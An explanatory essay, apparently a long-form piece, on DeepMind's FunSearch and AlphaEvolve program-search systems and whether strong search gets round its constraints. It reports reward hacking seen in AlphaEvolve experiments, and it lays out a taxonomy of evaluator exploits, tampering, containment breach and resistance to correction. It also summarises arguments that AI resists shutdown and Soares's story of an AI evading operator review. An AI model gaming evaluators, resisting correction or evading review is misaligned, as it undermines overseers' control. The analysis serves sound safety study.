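# AlphaEvolve and FunSearch: strong program search and the record on constraint circumvention

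## The claim under test and what would count as circumvention

FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) are Google DeepMind systems that search for computer programs. In both, a language model (the mutation model) reads earlier programs and writes altered versions, called candidate programs. The evaluator, which is code supplied by the user, runs each candidate program and returns a score. The system keeps the programs that score well and shows them to the mutation model again. This search loop can repeat many thousands of times without human involvement. FunSearch found new constructions in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements. AlphaEvolve has added results in geometry and matrix multiplication, and has improved scheduling in Google's data centres.

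The systems beat human experts' best results on some of these problems, so their search is strong in at least one ordinary sense. An older claim in the literature on AI risk is that a search strong enough to find plans that achieve hard goals will also find plans that get around the limits people set, because a limit is an obstacle like any other. If this holds for every strong search, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve should show signs of it, and if they show none, a sceptic may offer them as a counterexample. Whether either inference works depends on what the claim's proponents meant by search, and they did not all mean the same thing.

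### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has four premises.

1. Hard goals need search. Where nobody knows the way to a goal, a system has to generate many possible courses of action and keep those that lead to a good result.
2. For many goals, some of the best courses of action run through a human constraint. They disable an off switch, say, or use a computer that belongs to somebody else.
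3. A search good enough to find the solution people wanted will find those courses too, unless something specific keeps it away from them.
4. Keeping it away is difficult, because the same course can turn up in forms that nobody thought to forbid.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the classic case for the second premise in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that a system that seeks a goal and can improve itself has reason to model its own operation, to state its goals as a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and to protect that function from modification. From there he derived drives towards self-protection and acquiring resources. He used "drives" for tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so the argument leaves room for a designer to counteract them. His opening example is a chess robot that, without special precautions, resists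 shutdown, breaks into other machines and gathers resources for the sake of chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduced the self-protection argument to a conditional: if the goal is good chess, and a robot that is off plays no chess, then the robot should try to stay on.

The searcher in this version is a persistent agent, which carries goals, memory and plans across many actions. It must also represent itself as something in the world that can be switched off. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a Utrecht University research site, objects that an optimisation algorithm has a goal only relative to the search space on which people defined it. According to the post, it is therefore impossible by definition for a chess program to pursue chess by means outside the board, however much computing power it has.

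The objection seems right for a program that chooses among legal chess moves, because a move can change only the board and so cannot copy the program to another computer. The objection is much weaker for a search over programs. A line of Python can open a file, redefine a function or start another process if the machine is set up to allow it, and the space that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search already contains programs that do things their users never had in mind. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the sandbox, the restricted environment in which candidate programs run.

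Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that the danger comes from the search itself rather than the agent. It lies in "the search being strong and effective at all", he told Richard Ngo, and the details of the planning process matter much less. The main text for this claim is a transcript of their written conversations from September 2021 about how hard it is to align an AI, that is, to make it pursue what its builders intend. Ngo, an AI researcher, was the more optimistic of the two. Yudkowsky described the problem as a search for states that go into a result function and then into a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve generates a candidate program, runs it and scores the result, which closely matches that description.

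To remove the mind from the example, he proposed a time machine that emits whatever output will in fact lead to more paper clips. If nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paper clips, the output will reflect that fact, although the machine wants nothing. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* relates a conversation that makes the point more plainly: the problem people attribute to the AI that decides and acts comes from the difficulty of the search itself. Only a hard goal requires a powerful plan, and it is hard to specify a search for powerful plans that excludes the lethal ones.

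Ngo asked whether a system that only writes plans, either for people to read or for hypothetical situations, would be safer. Yudkowsky granted that a planner for hypothetical situations might be noticeably less dangerous, but said it would be one shell command away from the dangerous version. AlphaEvolve already takes that step in one respect, because its search loop runs every candidate program to score it, without waiting for a person to carry out the plan.

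Taken alone, these passages would cover both DeepMind systems, but other parts of the exchange narrow the claim considerably. Ngo paraphrased the argument as saying that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks "will need to" search in a general and flexible way, and so will be hard to confine to one region. Yudkowsky objected to the wording because very little is necessary across the whole space of possible designs. His prediction concerned the first general AI that present techniques are liable to produce. One could in principle build a driver of red cars that cannot drive blue ones, but the first red-car driver that training produces will probably drive blue cars as well. The third premise is therefore a forecast about what training tends to produce, which a single well-behaved system does not refute.

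He also allowed a possible exception for mathematics. A shallow system might prove something like the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by memorising many proof patterns and searching deeply, without abstracting mathematics as humans do. It would need an outer framework to direct the search, like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and that framework might be powerful enough without being reflective. He was not sure this would work, but his model of intelligence did not rule it out. Two years later, FunSearch roughly fit this description. A language model supplied the patterns and a simple outer loop directed the search, though the system wrote programs rather than proofs. AlphaEvolve fits less closely because its mutation models are far more general than GPT-3, the language model he and Ngo had at the time.

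Yudkowsky expected more trouble from science than from theorem-proving. He agreed with Ngo that it matters whether people or a machine check the answers, and added that a scientist also forms hypotheses about the real world and designs experiments to tell them apart. AlphaEvolve's data-centre work falls between science and theorem-proving, because it is meant to affect real hardware but people decide what to measure.

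MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a short restatement of the case, starts from the thesis that intelligence can in principle serve any compact goal. Yudkowsky's longer 2022 list, which has the same main title, is more specific about shutdown. It argues that a system cannot achieve almost all goals if it no longer exists, so accepting shutdown conflicts with consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by their results. MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people switch it off without itself seeking to be off. Yudkowsky added that many such lines of reasoning may appear only at high levels of intelligence. The search he describes is means-end reasoning by a very capable agent, which is much narrower than the time machine.

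*Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) gives the fullest defence of the fourth premise. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, describes an AI that sends experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception so thoroughly that any thought about evading its operators shuts down. The AI notices that very long instructions bring long delays. This happens because the operators stop to review them, but the AI cannot think this. It registers only a delay and a small risk that the laboratory will lock up for 200 years. It tries simplifying a plan and looking for flaws, a method that has lately served it well, but this fails to get its thinking moving again. Because a lock-up would be so damaging, and because it has recently received more computing power, it then translates the situation into an abstract graph with a goal state, a related method that it would normally keep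 for problems it knows better. The graph has nodes for the operators and weights for how carefully each of them checks. A brute-force search of the graph finds a solution, which is to send a dozen or so small requests first and wait for a particular weekday. The AI has got round human review through steps that each look harmless and that each helped elsewhere.

Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real systems to think in stranger ways. He argues that a system that is generally good at exploiting useful facts will also exploit the fact that deceiving its operators helps, as long as that remains true. The search he describes takes place inside one mind and relies on general habits of thought that training has built up over many problems.

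He saw two remedies. Builders can make the fact false, so that if the AI asks itself whether to deceive the operators, the correct answer is no. Or they can keep the AI from ever combining its habits of thought in a way that leads to that question, which he thinks requires a deep understanding of how it thinks. For a program search, an evaluator that no false solution can satisfy would be a case of the first remedy, because cheating would gain nothing.

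FunSearch and AlphaEvolve can therefore most directly test the broad formulation, in which strong search alone is enough. Omohundro's robot and Soares's laboratory AI both persist over time and interact with the people who might stop them. A search loop that picks programs by score need not do either.

### Four kinds of circumvention

"Getting round a constraint" covers acts as different as guessing what is on a test and breaking out of a building. None of the sources above classifies these acts, so the classification below is a new one, made for the two DeepMind systems. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts long lists quickly, and the evaluator times each candidate on ten test lists and checks the results.

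- An *evaluator exploit* is a high score won through a flaw in the evaluator instead of by doing the task. The program contains the ten sorted lists ready-made and prints them.
- *Evaluator tampering* is a change to the evaluator's code, data or running conditions. The program resets the clock that the evaluator reads.
- A *containment breach* is the use of systems or resources outside those the run was given. The program sends the lists over the network to a faster machine that nobody allotted to it.
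- *Resistance to correction* is action to avoid being stopped, changed or detected. The program leaves a copy of itself running after the time limit, or erases the log that would show what it did.

These definitions concern what happens, regardless of motive. A program that prints stored answers may exist because one lucky change earned a high score, with no plan to cheat anywhere in the system.

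An exploit can differ only slightly from tampering. One AlphaEvolve user reported a program that defined a new type of list with its own meaning of "length". If the evaluator simply used the length that the list returned, this was an exploit, because the evaluator itself was unchanged. Replacing the length function that the evaluator calls would have been tampering, because it would have changed the conditions under which the evaluator runs.

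*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind user study, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months and found that reward hacking (exploiting the evaluator) was a frequent failure pattern. The common view that strong program search never tried to get round its constraints is therefore wrong about evaluator exploits. Bäuerle and colleagues state that AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, which rules out the most direct form of tampering. A search of the literature on AlphaEvolve and FunSearch found no reports of containment breaches or resistance to correction.

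Omohundro expected almost all advanced systems to protect their "utility measurement systems from corruption". A robot that cares about winning at chess, for example, has a reason to keep its count of wins accurate. An evaluator exploit corrupts the measurement, which counts against reading exploits as a first small step towards the drives he listed. One would expect such exploits wherever only the returned score matters, and they can occur in a system with no drive to protect anything.

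### When silence is evidence

The absence of reported breaches or resistance counts against the claim only if circumvention was possible, it would have raised the score or served some goal of the system, and someone would have noticed it.

If the sandbox has no network connection, no candidate program will reach another machine, however strong the search. If a program does reach another machine but doesn't score better as a result, a search loop that selects only by score won't favor it. A single run of AlphaEvolve can produce tens of thousands of programs, so an odd attempt that failed could easily go unread.

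The reason all three must hold is a matter of probability. Let C be the claim that a search of this strength will find and use ways round its constraints, and let R be the rival view that it mostly will not. Bayes' rule gives the credence that C deserves after a silent record:

P(C | silence) = P(silence | C) × P(C) / [P(silence | C) × P(C) + P(silence | R) × P(R)]

Suppose P(C) and P(R) are both 0.5. Suppose also that where circumvention is possible and would raise the score, the search finds it with probability 0.9 if C is true and 0.1 if R is true. These numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters.

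| Conditions of the run | P(silence) if C is true | P(silence) if R is true | Credence in C after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumvention is impossible, or brings no gain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Possible and rewarded; people notice 1 case in 10 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 48% |
| Possible and rewarded; people notice 8 cases in 10 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 23% |

In the top row, a silent record is certain under both hypotheses, so each run multiplies the odds by one, and they are still even after 2,300 experiments. In the bottom row, one silent record lowers the claim's probability from 50% to 23%, and further independent runs of the same kind would soon bring it close to zero. The middle row is perhaps the most instructive, because circumvention is possible and rewarded there, but a silent record is still almost no evidence against the claim when hardly anyone is checking for circumvention.

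The same arithmetic limits how much evaluator exploits can support C. C predicts frequent exploits, but so does the much more modest hypothesis that any optimiser drifts towards whatever its score rewards. Bäuerle and colleagues note that reward hacking is common in many evolutionary and reinforcement-learning systems. If both hypotheses give exploits a probability of 0.95, observing them favours neither hypothesis over the other. The exploits do count heavily against the idea that a strong search keeps to the intended task by default, but they provide little evidence about whether it would leave its sandbox.

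Soares applied similar reasoning to capability. He wrote that it may well seem easy to make an AI non-deceptive while it is young, and that this "wouldn't be much evidence" about what happens once it can get the same benefits by more abstract routes. If the claim predicts good behaviour below some level of generality, good behaviour below that level can't refute it, but evidence from below that level can't support it either. Anyone who dismisses AlphaEvolve's clean record on containment because the system is too limited to matter should therefore be equally reluctant to cite its exploits as a sign of what a more general system would do.

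## How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for programs

A clean record's value as evidence depends partly on how strong the search was, which is hard to judge without knowing what each part of the system does and who supplied it. FunSearch is the simpler of the two systems, and AlphaEvolve keeps its basic design. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch as a method for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score. The user supplies an evaluator, which does the scoring, and a first program, which can be trivial.

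### The skeleton and the cap set problem

FunSearch's main example is the cap set problem, which concerns vectors of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, added modulo 3 so that 1 + 2 = 0. A cap set is a collection of these vectors in which no three different ones add up to zero in every entry. Geometrically, no three of them lie on a line, where lines may wrap around the edge of the grid. The task is to find the largest cap set for a given n. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to n = 6, and brute force is hopeless at n = 8, where there are around 3^1,600 possibilities.

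Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that the search usually went better when they wrote most of the program themselves and left the mutation model one function of a few lines than when the model wrote the complete program. They called the fixed part the skeleton. For cap sets, it is a greedy algorithm, which adds one vector at a time and never removes one. The open function, `priority`, takes a vector and returns a number. The skeleton adds the vector with the highest number, rules out every vector that would now complete a line, and repeats this until no vectors are left. The score is the size of the finished set.

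The starting version of `priority` returns 0 for every vector, so they all tie. The full code, in the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, breaks ties in dictionary order. For the nine vectors in dimension 2, the skeleton proceeds as follows.

| Step | Vector taken | Vectors newly struck out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) | none |
| 2 | (0,1) | (0,2) |
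| 3 | (1,0) | (2,0), (2,2) |
| 4 | (1,1) | (1,2), (2,1) |

At step 2, for example, the skeleton rejects (0,2) because (0,0) + (0,1) + (0,2) = (0,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3. After step 4 it has rejected five vectors and kept four, so the score is 4.

No cap set in dimension 2 has more than four vectors. Suppose one had five. Each of the grid's three columns is a line and can hold at most two of them, so they must split 2, 2 and 1. Let P be the vector alone in its column. The other four vectors all lie on the three other lines through P, so one of those lines contains P and two more vectors, which a cap set does not allow. More than one cap set has four vectors. Romera-Paredes (2024), for example, used (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,2) to illustrate the problem in a keynote talk.

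In dimension 2, then, the search has nothing to improve, but larger dimensions leave it more room. With a constant priority, the skeleton always ends up with exactly the vectors made of 0s and 1s, because any vector that contains a 2 completes a line with two earlier ones (replace every 2 with 0 to get one, and every 2 with 1 to get the other). The score is therefore 2^n, or 256 in dimension 8. The best function that FunSearch found there gives 512, a new record, with the same skeleton, so the whole gain came from a better ranking. Rather surprisingly, a good ranking does not need to consider which vectors the skeleton has already taken, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues saw no improvement when they allowed functions that did.

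### One cycle of FunSearch

In each cycle, FunSearch takes two programs from a database of those found so far and pastes them into a prompt, naming the lower-scoring one `priority_v0` and the higher-scoring one `priority_v1`. The prompt ends with the first line of a function called `priority_v2`, and the mutation model continues the text by writing its body. With two examples, the model can use a pattern they share or combine their ideas. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two examples worked better than one and that more than two added little.

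FunSearch's mutation model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model with extra training on code. FunSearch never changes Codey's weights, so only the stock of programs improves during a run. The model writes four new functions for each prompt.

FunSearch puts each new function into the skeleton and runs the resulting program on a set of inputs, such as several values of n. It then combines the scores into one number, such as their mean. It discards any program that produces an invalid output or exceeds the limits on time and memory, which for cap sets were 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes. It adds all the other programs to the database, including mediocre ones.

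The database consists of ten separate populations, called islands, each starting with a copy of the user's first program. For every prompt, FunSearch picks an island at random, takes both programs from it and adds the new programs to the same island. Every four hours, it clears the five islands whose best programs are weakest. Each cleared island restarts with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. A single population can easily get stuck with a design that no small change will improve. With ten populations, a stuck one takes up a tenth of the effort for a few hours until a reset clears it.

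### How FunSearch picks the programs to build on

Within an island, FunSearch groups together the programs that have identical scores on every input. It then chooses a group, or cluster, with a probability that rises steeply with its score:

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T), where T = T₀ × (1 − (n mod N) / N)

s_i is the overall score of cluster i, and n is now the number of programs on the island. T₀ and N are settings, which were 0.1 and 30,000 in the published runs. The first formula is a softmax, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities. T is its temperature, and a lower T gives the top-scoring clusters a higher probability. T falls steadily as the island gains programs and returns to T₀ after every 30,000.

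These settings make selection strongly favor higher scores. A cluster whose score is higher by 1 is exp(1/T) times as likely to be chosen, regardless of how its programs got the extra point. That is about 22,000 times at T = 0.1 and about 485 million times once the island holds 15,000 programs. If the score is the size of a cap set in a given dimension, one extra vector lets a cluster supply nearly all the prompts on its island. Most of the variety must then come from the islands and from differences between programs with equal scores.

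Inside the chosen cluster, FunSearch prefers shorter programs. If L_i is the length of program i in characters, its probability is proportional to

exp(−λ_i / T_p), where λ_i = (L_i − L_min) / (L_max + 10⁻⁶)

and T_p is 1. (The published version defines length as a negative number, which taken literally would favour longer programs. The form above follows the stated aim.) The preference is mild. Given one program of 100 characters and one of 200, FunSearch takes the shorter about 62% of the time. It also applies only between programs with the same scores, so it would not hold back a long program that scored higher by cheating.

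Even a mild preference for short programs can affect what the search finds over many cycles, because such programs tend to describe regular objects. The clearest example is admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. Fewer than 1% of the complete admissible sets of one type have a certain symmetry, yet all three runs that found a complete set of that type found one with that symmetry. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this to the brevity of symmetric descriptions and to the model's tendency to write code as people do.

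### What AlphaEvolve changed

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) kept FunSearch's loop and expanded nearly every part of it. The paper's comparison of the two systems includes the following differences.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Time to evaluate one program | up to 20 minutes on one CPU | hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
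| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Effect of a larger model | none | better results |

The user marks the parts of a file that may change, called evolve blocks, by placing special comments before and after them. Everything outside the blocks is the skeleton, and the evaluator is an ordinary function that calls the evolved code. One file can have several blocks. In an example that trains an image classifier, they contain the network, the training settings and the list of imported libraries.

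The mutation model writes a diff, because rewriting a long file for each small change would be wasteful. The diff is a list of edits, each giving a passage to find and the text to replace it with. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent program and evaluates the result. For short programs, the user can ask for a complete rewrite instead. These edits can add up to a thorough redesign. In the search for faster matrix multiplication, 15 mutations changed the optimiser, the starting values, the quantity the program minimises and the ranges of its settings.

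AlphaEvolve's prompts are much richer than FunSearch's. They contain earlier programs with their scores, and the user can add instructions, equations or whole research papers. AlphaEvolve can also use the language model to write instructions for the prompt, which then evolve in a separate database. The published results came from using two language models together to propose changes to programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and supplied many proposals, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.

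Evaluation can proceed in stages. A new program first runs on small or easy tests, and only if it does well does it go on to harder ones, so weak programs use little computing time. Evaluating a single program can take about 100 compute-hours, which is practical because AlphaEvolve needs relatively few samples. The evaluator may return several scores, and Novikov and colleagues found that extra metrics often helped even when they cared about only one. They suspect this is because programs that are good in different ways make the prompts more varied. A separate language model can also grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as simplicity.

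AlphaEvolve's database combines islands with an approach based on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts programs by type and keeps the best of each type. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives code length and complexity as examples of features that can define a type. For example, a program can survive because it is the best of the short programs, even if longer ones perform better.

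### Search mode

For mathematics, the largest change is probably search mode. FunSearch's programs construct an object directly, as the greedy skeleton does. In search mode, each program instead searches for one. The evaluator gives it the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. The program's score is the score of the best object it finds. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used this as their standard method in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* wherever they wanted a good object and did not need a general formula for it.

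Generating a search procedure can work better than generating an object directly, because a call to a language model is slow and expensive, whereas many mathematical objects take almost no time to score. If each call yields only one object, ordinary search methods can do better by testing far more objects. A search procedure produced by a single call may test millions of objects by itself. Early in a run, the successful procedures tend to make large, crude improvements, and later ones specialise in fine adjustments. The final object often comes from a chain of quite different programs, each starting where an earlier one stopped.

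Search mode has one search inside another, and the language model writes only the procedures for the inner search. These procedures are usually plain numerical optimisation, which will move towards any object that the scoring rule overrates. Anyone who uses search mode has to expect a single candidate program to test millions of objects against the scoring rule.

The drawback is that the programs become harder to understand. Georgiev and colleagues also used a generalizer mode, closer to FunSearch, in which AlphaEvolve evolves one program that must work for many problem sizes.

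### How much searching the systems do

FunSearch's published results took about a million samples each. A typical run used 15 samplers, which are copies of the mutation model, and 150 evaluators on ordinary CPUs (the supplement's list of settings gives 140). Finding one of the admissible sets took about two million programs. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* estimates that repeating that experiment with StarCoder, an open model, would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400. Luck still matters at this scale, since only 4 of 140 runs reached the cap set of size 512.

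AlphaEvolve uses far fewer samples, only thousands, but in search mode each sample can do much more searching. A few thousand programs that each try a million objects make several billion attempts. Georgiev and colleagues gave some idea of the cost using an autocorrelation problem, which asks how small the overlap of a function with a reflected copy of itself can be. Runs with 20 parallel threads beat the best published bound much sooner than runs with two, but needed more model calls in total. The cheapest way to beat the bound was to make many runs with a small model, which cost a few dollars in total for model use.

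Comparing a search with another method is more informative about its strength than counting the programs it tries. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared FunSearch on five admissible-set problems with a leading SAT solver, a general-purpose program for finding values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. They split each problem into 1,024 parts and gave the solver at least 50 hours on each part. The solver solved only the smallest problem unaided, and three when given constraints that a mathematician had worked out by hand. FunSearch solved four. It solved the fifth and largest only after the researchers had read one of its earlier programs, noticed the symmetry in it and restricted the search to symmetric sets.

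### What selection adds

A language model can write programs without a search loop, but the loop lets it accumulate improvements over many samples. Suppose, for illustration, that a good program needs 15 separate changes, each with a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in a sample. If each change raises the score by itself, a loop that keeps improvements will collect all 15 in about 1,500 samples. Without the loop, the model would have to produce all 15 in a single sample, which would take about 10³⁰ samples.

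This advantage depends on successive changes each raising the score. If a change helps only in combination with others, the loop is unlikely to keep it until they appear, although islands and separate types preserve some weaker programs. Likewise, a way around a constraint that takes five steps, none of which raises the score alone, is hard to find by selection unless the mutation model writes all five at once. Stronger models can write longer pieces of working code in one go, so AlphaEvolve should be less limited in this way than FunSearch was.

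Both teams tested how much each part contributes with ablations, experiments that remove one part and leave the rest in place. FunSearch's ablations used five runs of each version on the problem of finding the largest admissible set. The full system found the complete set in two runs. The version with one earlier program per prompt instead of two found it in one run, but a difference of one run in five means very little. Three other versions never found it. One had a single island, one always used the original prompt instead of building on earlier results, and one had no skeleton. The last two produced much smaller sets on average than the other versions, which is better evidence than the count of successes.

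A further test replaced the language model with random changes to the code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues consulted FunSearch's best programs when tuning these changes, yet repeatedly had to add operations they had missed. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 vectors short of the complete set of 3,003. Runs with StarCoder instead of Codey also failed to complete the set, but they did improve on the earlier bound for cap sets. A language model's knowledge of ordinary code therefore matters a great deal, while the choice between these two models mattered less. Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt that the model used much information about the problem itself, and regard it as a source of varied, valid programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea.

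Novikov and colleagues ran similar tests on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Removing evolution or the problem-specific context made the results worse on both. On matrix multiplication, the full system also did better than a version using only a small model, one in which only one function could evolve, and one whose instructions did not evolve. The results are averages over three runs, on problems where AlphaEvolve had already done well.

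The loop matters less on other problems. In *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues took nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and sampled programs at random from a language model. This matched AlphaEvolve on two of the problems and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, on eight. They suggest that some of the published improvements may come from how people formulated the problems, which made them easy to solve.

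### Whose knowledge guides the search

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) goes further and argues that, for mathematical bounds, the main difficulty is designing a good search space, which human experts do. The paper also looked at evolving scaffolds, the code that organises a language model's work on a task. The scores were noisy and the test sets small, so the search tended to select scaffolds that were not the best, and a simple majority vote designed by hand beat them.

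A one-sentence hint from an expert can change what AlphaEvolve finds. Georgiev and colleagues asked it for small Nikodym sets in a plane over a finite field with q elements. (For every point of the plane, a Nikodym set contains a line through that point, except perhaps the point itself.) Without hints, the best sets it found omitted on the order of q log q of the plane's q² points. The researchers then added to the prompt that omitting about q^(3/2) points was possible, which is many more when q is large, but did not say how. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that omitted on that order of points, and eventually matched the known bound in several different ways. The researchers report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem was using it.

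Accounts differ on how much work this takes. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, while Bäuerle and colleagues found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both may well be right, since Georgiev's group included people who had helped build the system and who worked through dozens of loosely related problems. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users of the commercial version must supply working code, not just a plain-language description.

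Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics, but for which nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. The search is still strong, because it finds things that capable people had looked for and missed. But much of its strength comes from skeletons, starting programs, scoring rules and hints that people chose to make the wanted solutions easier to find. Nobody provided similar help for finding routes out of the sandbox, so success on a hard mathematical problem is weaker evidence that the search could find such a route than it would be if the system had solved the problem unaided.

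## Evaluators that check a mathematical object exactly

In the sorting example, it was cheating for a program to store the ten sorted lists and print them, but in much of mathematics printing a stored answer would count as success. If a mathematician wants a large cap set in dimension 8, a program that only prints 512 stored vectors has produced one, provided that the vectors form a cap set. An exact verifier can check this from the vectors alone.

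For any two vectors, exactly one third vector completes a line with them, so the verifier computes that vector for each pair and looks for it in the set. For a set of 512 vectors, it checks 130,816 pairs. If none of these third vectors is in the set, the set is a cap set and scores 512. The arithmetic uses only whole numbers modulo 3, so there is no rounding. Novikov and colleagues describe the same arrangement for graphs, which are networks of points and links. The evaluator runs the evolved code to get a graph, checks that it has the required property and returns its size.

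The score therefore depends only on the object. Two programs that print the same vectors get the same score, and a set that contains a line is invalid however clever the code that produced it. An exact verifier thus puts Soares's first remedy into practice.

### Matrix multiplication as a list of equations

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the number of multiplications needed to multiply two matrices, which are square or rectangular tables of numbers. Write the entries of two 2×2 matrices as a₁₁, a₁₂ and so on, and b₁₁, b₁₂ and so on. The top right entry of their product is

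c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

The textbook method needs two multiplications for each of the four entries, eight in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. Two of his seven products are m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. Their sum is c₁₂, because the −a₁₁b₂₂ in m₃ cancels the +a₁₁b₂₂ in m₅.

Every algorithm of this type has the same form. It makes r products, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of entries of the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries of the second, and it then adds up the products with further weights to get the answer. Number the entries of each matrix in a single list. Let u, v and w be the three sets of weights. The algorithm is correct if

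Σₗ uᵢₗ vⱼₗ wₖₗ = Tᵢⱼₖ for every i, j and k

where l runs from 1 to r. Tᵢⱼₖ is 1 if aᵢbⱼ belongs in cₖ, and 0 if it does not. The block of numbers T is a tensor, a table with three directions instead of two, and the definition of matrix multiplication fixes it completely. An algorithm with r multiplications is thus a way to write T as a sum of r simple terms. The smallest possible r is the rank of T.

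In Strassen's example, one of these equations requires the coefficient of a₁₁b₂₂ in c₁₂ to be 0. The weights from m₃ and m₅ contribute −1 and +1, so the equation holds.

For 4×4 matrices, each of the three matrices has 16 entries, so there are 16³ = 4,096 equations. Of these, 64 have a 1 on the right and the rest have a 0. With r = 48 there are 2,304 unknown weights, and finding values that satisfy all the equations is very hard. Checking proposed values only requires substituting them into the equations. This takes about 197,000 products of three numbers, which a computer can calculate almost instantly.

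Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4×4 matrices using 49 multiplications. It first treats each matrix as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, which requires seven products of blocks, and then computes each of those products with seven multiplications. According to Novikov and colleagues, nobody had found a decomposition with fewer than 49 terms, one per multiplication, over any field of characteristic 0 (such as the rational, real or complex numbers) in 56 years. AlphaEvolve found one with 48 terms over the complex numbers.

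Saving one multiplication out of 49 compounds when the method is applied recursively. A 1,024×1,024 matrix can be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks five times over, so the number of multiplications falls from 49⁵ to 48⁵, a drop of about 10%.

### From approximate numbers to an exact algorithm

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the 2,304 weights, rather than writing them directly. The program uses gradient descent, a standard numerical method that starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the total error in the equations. This method produces weights such as 0.4999997, which satisfy the equations only approximately.

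The evaluator therefore rounds every weight, or its real and imaginary parts if it is complex, to the nearest integer or half-integer before scoring the result. Products of three half-integers are multiples of 1/8, which a computer can add without error, so the evaluator can check each equation exactly. Novikov and colleagues also asked in the prompt for programs that produce nearly whole values, since rounding would ruin most other solutions.

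A tolerance would be dangerous here. For two independent vectors x and y, the tensor x⊗x⊗y + x⊗y⊗x + y⊗x⊗x has rank 3 (⊗ is the product that builds a tensor out of vectors). Yet the two-term expression

(1/ε) [(x + εy)⊗(x + εy)⊗(x + εy) − x⊗x⊗x]

differs from it only by terms that shrink in proportion to ε. A search that earned credit for small errors could push ε towards zero and appear to have reached rank 2. An exact comparison gives it nothing for this, however small ε becomes.

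The evolved program also rewrote its own loss function, the error measure that its gradient descent tries to reduce. The new version adds random noise to the target tensor, overwrites some of the weights with noise (named "hallucination loss" in the code), penalises large values and pulls the weights towards integers and half-integers. The loss function only steers the program's internal search, so rewriting it is harmless and does not tamper with the evaluator. The score comes from code outside the evolve block and depends on the lowest rank the program reaches and on the share of random starts that reach it. A loss function that always returned zero would not improve the score, because it would leave the program with useless weights.

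Novikov and colleagues tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve beat the best published multiplication count on 14, matched it on 38 and did worse on two.

| Sizes of the two matrices | Best published count | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3×4 and 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 and 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 and 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 3×3 and 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 4×4 and 4×9 | 104 | 108 |
| 6×6 and 6×6 | 153 | 156 |

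Other researchers independently found the count of 90 at about the same time. The evolved programs often ran out of memory for sizes beyond 5×5.

### What the 48 multiplications are worth

AlphaEvolve's count of 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices was new only for recursive algorithms over the complex numbers. Algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, but they are not decompositions of the tensor and do not work recursively. Some may rely on ab = ba, which holds for numbers but generally fails when a and b are matrix blocks. In arithmetic modulo 2, another Google DeepMind project had reached 47 in 2022.

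Its algorithm also works on real matrices, but the intermediate products are then complex, and one complex multiplication normally costs three or four real ones. The following month, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed this restriction. The same paper converted AlphaEvolve's complex algorithm for 3×4 and 4×7 matrices into one with rational weights. The conversion uses the identity

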